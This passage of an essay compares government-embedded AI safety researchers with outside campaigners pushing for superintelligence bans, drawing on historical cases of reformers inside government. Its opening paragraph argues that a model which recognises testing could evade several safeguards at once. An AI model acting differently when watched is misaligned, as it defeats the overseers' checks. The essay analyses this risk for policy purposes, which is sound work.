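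The two camps also disagree about how much each added safeguard helps. The co-founder suspects that insiders are content to keep adding imperfect safeguards because they expect the failures to be independent. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous model in ten, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only one dangerous model in a thousand gets past all three. But a model that recognises when people are testing it might evade all three in the same way, and then they could still miss one in ten. A fourth safeguard of the same quality cuts the remaining risk by 90% if the failures are independent, but achieves almost nothing if they all have the same cause. In that case the outsiders are right to demand something more drastic. The co-founder thinks that audits, liability and limits on deployment fail for different reasons, so they should be more independent than technical safeguards. He admits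 that these rules partly depend on technical checks to catch anything.

### What has outside pressure achieved?

Alfour's *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) sets out the opposite strategy. ControlAI cold-emails politicians, meets them and tells them directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Experts had warned Alfour that politicians would not listen. By February 2026, after little more than a year, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had backed its campaign for binding regulation. Alfour accuses much of the safety field, including the safety institutes, of repeatedly finding respectable reasons to avoid mentioning extinction.

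One critic replied that only about 35 of the 112 sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The critic looked up five of those MPs and found that just one had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Alfour pointed to two debates in the House of Lords that January. CeSIA's executive director called the result impressive, although he follows a different strategy. The result is good evidence that the experts were wrong about whether politicians would listen, but an MP gives up very little by signing.

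The campaign then increased its demands. By July more than 125 lawmakers supported it, according to Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. It covers systems that could seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading human authorities. It would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

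Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A bill from a backbench MP very rarely becomes law without government support.

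At Labour's autumn conference Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, explained his refusal by saying that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer whom Breese quotes called the copyright claim an overstatement, since a developer who copies protected work could be sued by its owners but probably not prosecuted. In a letter to a committee chair on 23 September, however, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

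An even broader American bill, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, has also met resistance. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

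### Do insiders and outsiders help each other?

Sobel was among the MPs present when Burnham called for human control of AI on 30 November, eleven weeks after the lawmakers' letter, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). Burnham credited AISI, AI companies and other leaders, but not the 70 lawmakers, and he didn't propose a ban. The Prime Minister's Office announced that he had promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the G20 presidency, which partly addresses the lawmakers' second request.

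That may overstate the insiders' success, because prime ministers seldom thank campaigners whose main demand they have refused. CeSIA's co-founder accepts that outside pressure may have helped insiders gain access later. Insiders can also help campaigners. In a House of Lords exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a peer pressed ministers by quoting AISI's warning about "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems". Ministers would have found the same warning easier to dismiss if it had come from a campaigner. AISI's wording also bears on Alfour's complaint about respectable evasions. It omits the word "extinction" but keeps the danger that most people who fear extinction from AI have in mind, so it mostly rephrases their concern rather than weakening it.

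Work inside government can also undercut a campaign. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer on superintelligence given in December, Narayan (2025) said that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and pointed to AISI's role in building evidence about such risks. That was true, and gathering evidence before legislating is often wise. But a government that employs good safety researchers can always answer a demand for action by mentioning them, and AISI's staff can't easily object in public that evidence is no substitute for a law.

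Some organisations do both kinds of work. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, CeSIA and two other groups publicly urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI (AI Safety Connect, *Statement on RSI 2026*, 2026). *Best practices already exist*, a forum post by CeSIA's co-founder, credits a single ControlAI employee with getting a cross-party group of Canadian MPs on record about AI risk. Embedded officials have much less freedom to do both, so they depend on outsiders to make the demands they can't.

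### Dams, refuges and green officials

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), on the Tennessee Valley Authority, is the best-known study of what can go wrong when reformers join public bodies. Congress created the authority in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and help a poor region. To win local support, the authority handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which were close to an association of better-off farmers.

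The bargain gave the authority powerful allies who helped protect its electricity programme. But the farm programme came to favour prosperous farmers and did little for tenants and Black farmers. The authority also ended up opposing other federal agencies that were trying to help the rural poor. Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to protect itself and changes its goals as a result.

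An embedded researcher has far less power than the colleges had, so she is unlikely to redirect a ministry in this way. AISI is a closer parallel to the agency Selznick studied, because it is also a young public body that needs powerful organisations, in this case AI companies, to cooperate. But Selznick studied only one agency, in the 1940s, and later scholars have disputed how much of its retreat the bargain explains.

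Australian feminists had more success. In 1973 Prime Minister Gough Whitlam appointed Elizabeth Reid as his adviser on women's affairs, and over the next two decades many feminists took government posts. These "femocrats" helped win public money for women's refuges and childcare, and worked on the Sex Discrimination Act of 1984. Hester Eisenstein, who interviewed many of them for *Inside Agitators* (1996), found that they relied on the women's movement outside government, although some of its members accused them of selling out. Those accusations gave the femocrats a reason to keep showing what they had achieved.

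Their access was fragile, too. In 1977 Malcolm Fraser's government moved the women's office out of the prime minister's department, and the office's head, Sara Dowse, resigned. A Labor government moved it back in 1983, and a conservative one moved it out again in 2004.

Eisenstein had worked in the New South Wales government herself, so she was a sympathetic witness. Feminists also had advantages that safety researchers lack. Women are half the electorate, and anyone could see whether a refuge had opened, whereas few voters can tell whether a ministry's test for deceptive AI is any good.

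The Swedish political scientists Erik Hysing and Jan Olsson studied local government officials who were also committed environmentalists, a group more like embedded researchers. They found that these "inside activists" used their expertise and their contacts in environmental groups to push councils towards greener policies, sometimes by working quietly around their superiors. So a strong commitment can survive an ordinary public job. But a study of people who are still activists can't show how many others gave up, which is what a safety researcher would most like to know. Many of the Swedish officials also worked on environmental policy, where their cause was part of the job. Voters may also object to officials who work around their elected superiors to pursue a private cause, however good it is.

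### What may an official say?

Several current employees of AI companies endorsed Sanders's bill by name, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. A British civil servant who publicly backed Sobel's bill would probably break impartiality rules. Under the Civil Service Code, officials must serve governments of any party equally well, may not disclose official information without authority, and may not frustrate a policy once ministers have decided it. They also normally need permission to publish anything about their work.

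These rules still leave staff some room to speak publicly. Geoffrey Irving published frank essays about AISI while he worked there. But AISI's directors could not have counted on the public seeing their warning to Burnham, because releasing it was the prime minister's choice.

European Commission staff have a clearer procedure. An official who wants to publish something about the EU's work must tell her superiors first, and they have 30 working days to object. If they don't reply, she may publish. To refuse, they must show that publication could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests.

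American officials have some constitutional protection when they speak as private citizens on public questions. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court ruled that this protection does not cover what they say as part of their official duties. A tester's report on a model is part of those duties, and the halt in publication in June 2026 showed how easily superiors can stop such reports. Secrecy rules in defence work are even stricter.

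There is a good case for such limits. A minister will not admit doubts to an adviser who might post them online, and an official who campaigns for one party's policy will find it hard to serve the next government. But the limits also make dilution harder to detect, because outsiders can't tell an official who has stopped caring from one who keeps arguing and losing.

An official who thinks a policy is dangerous can argue against it internally, and in Britain she can take a breach of the Civil Service Code to the Civil Service Commission. A complaint to the Commission helps if someone tells her to falsify a test result, but not if a minister reads an honest result and decides to go ahead anyway. Under the code, an official who cannot carry out her instructions will have to resign.

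A researcher can resign in protest only once, and she loses her access when she does. Breese notes that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his warning brought superintelligence to wide public attention. A junior official at an energy ministry can't expect that much attention, and she would still have to keep official secrets after she left. In Australia, Dowse's resignation made public her objection to moving the women's office out of the prime minister's department, but the office did not return for six years.

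Before she accepts a post, a researcher can ask for a written agreement on what she may publish. She could also write down which decisions would make her leave and give a copy to a friend outside government, because two years of work such as forecasting electricity demand may change her idea of what is worth resigning over.
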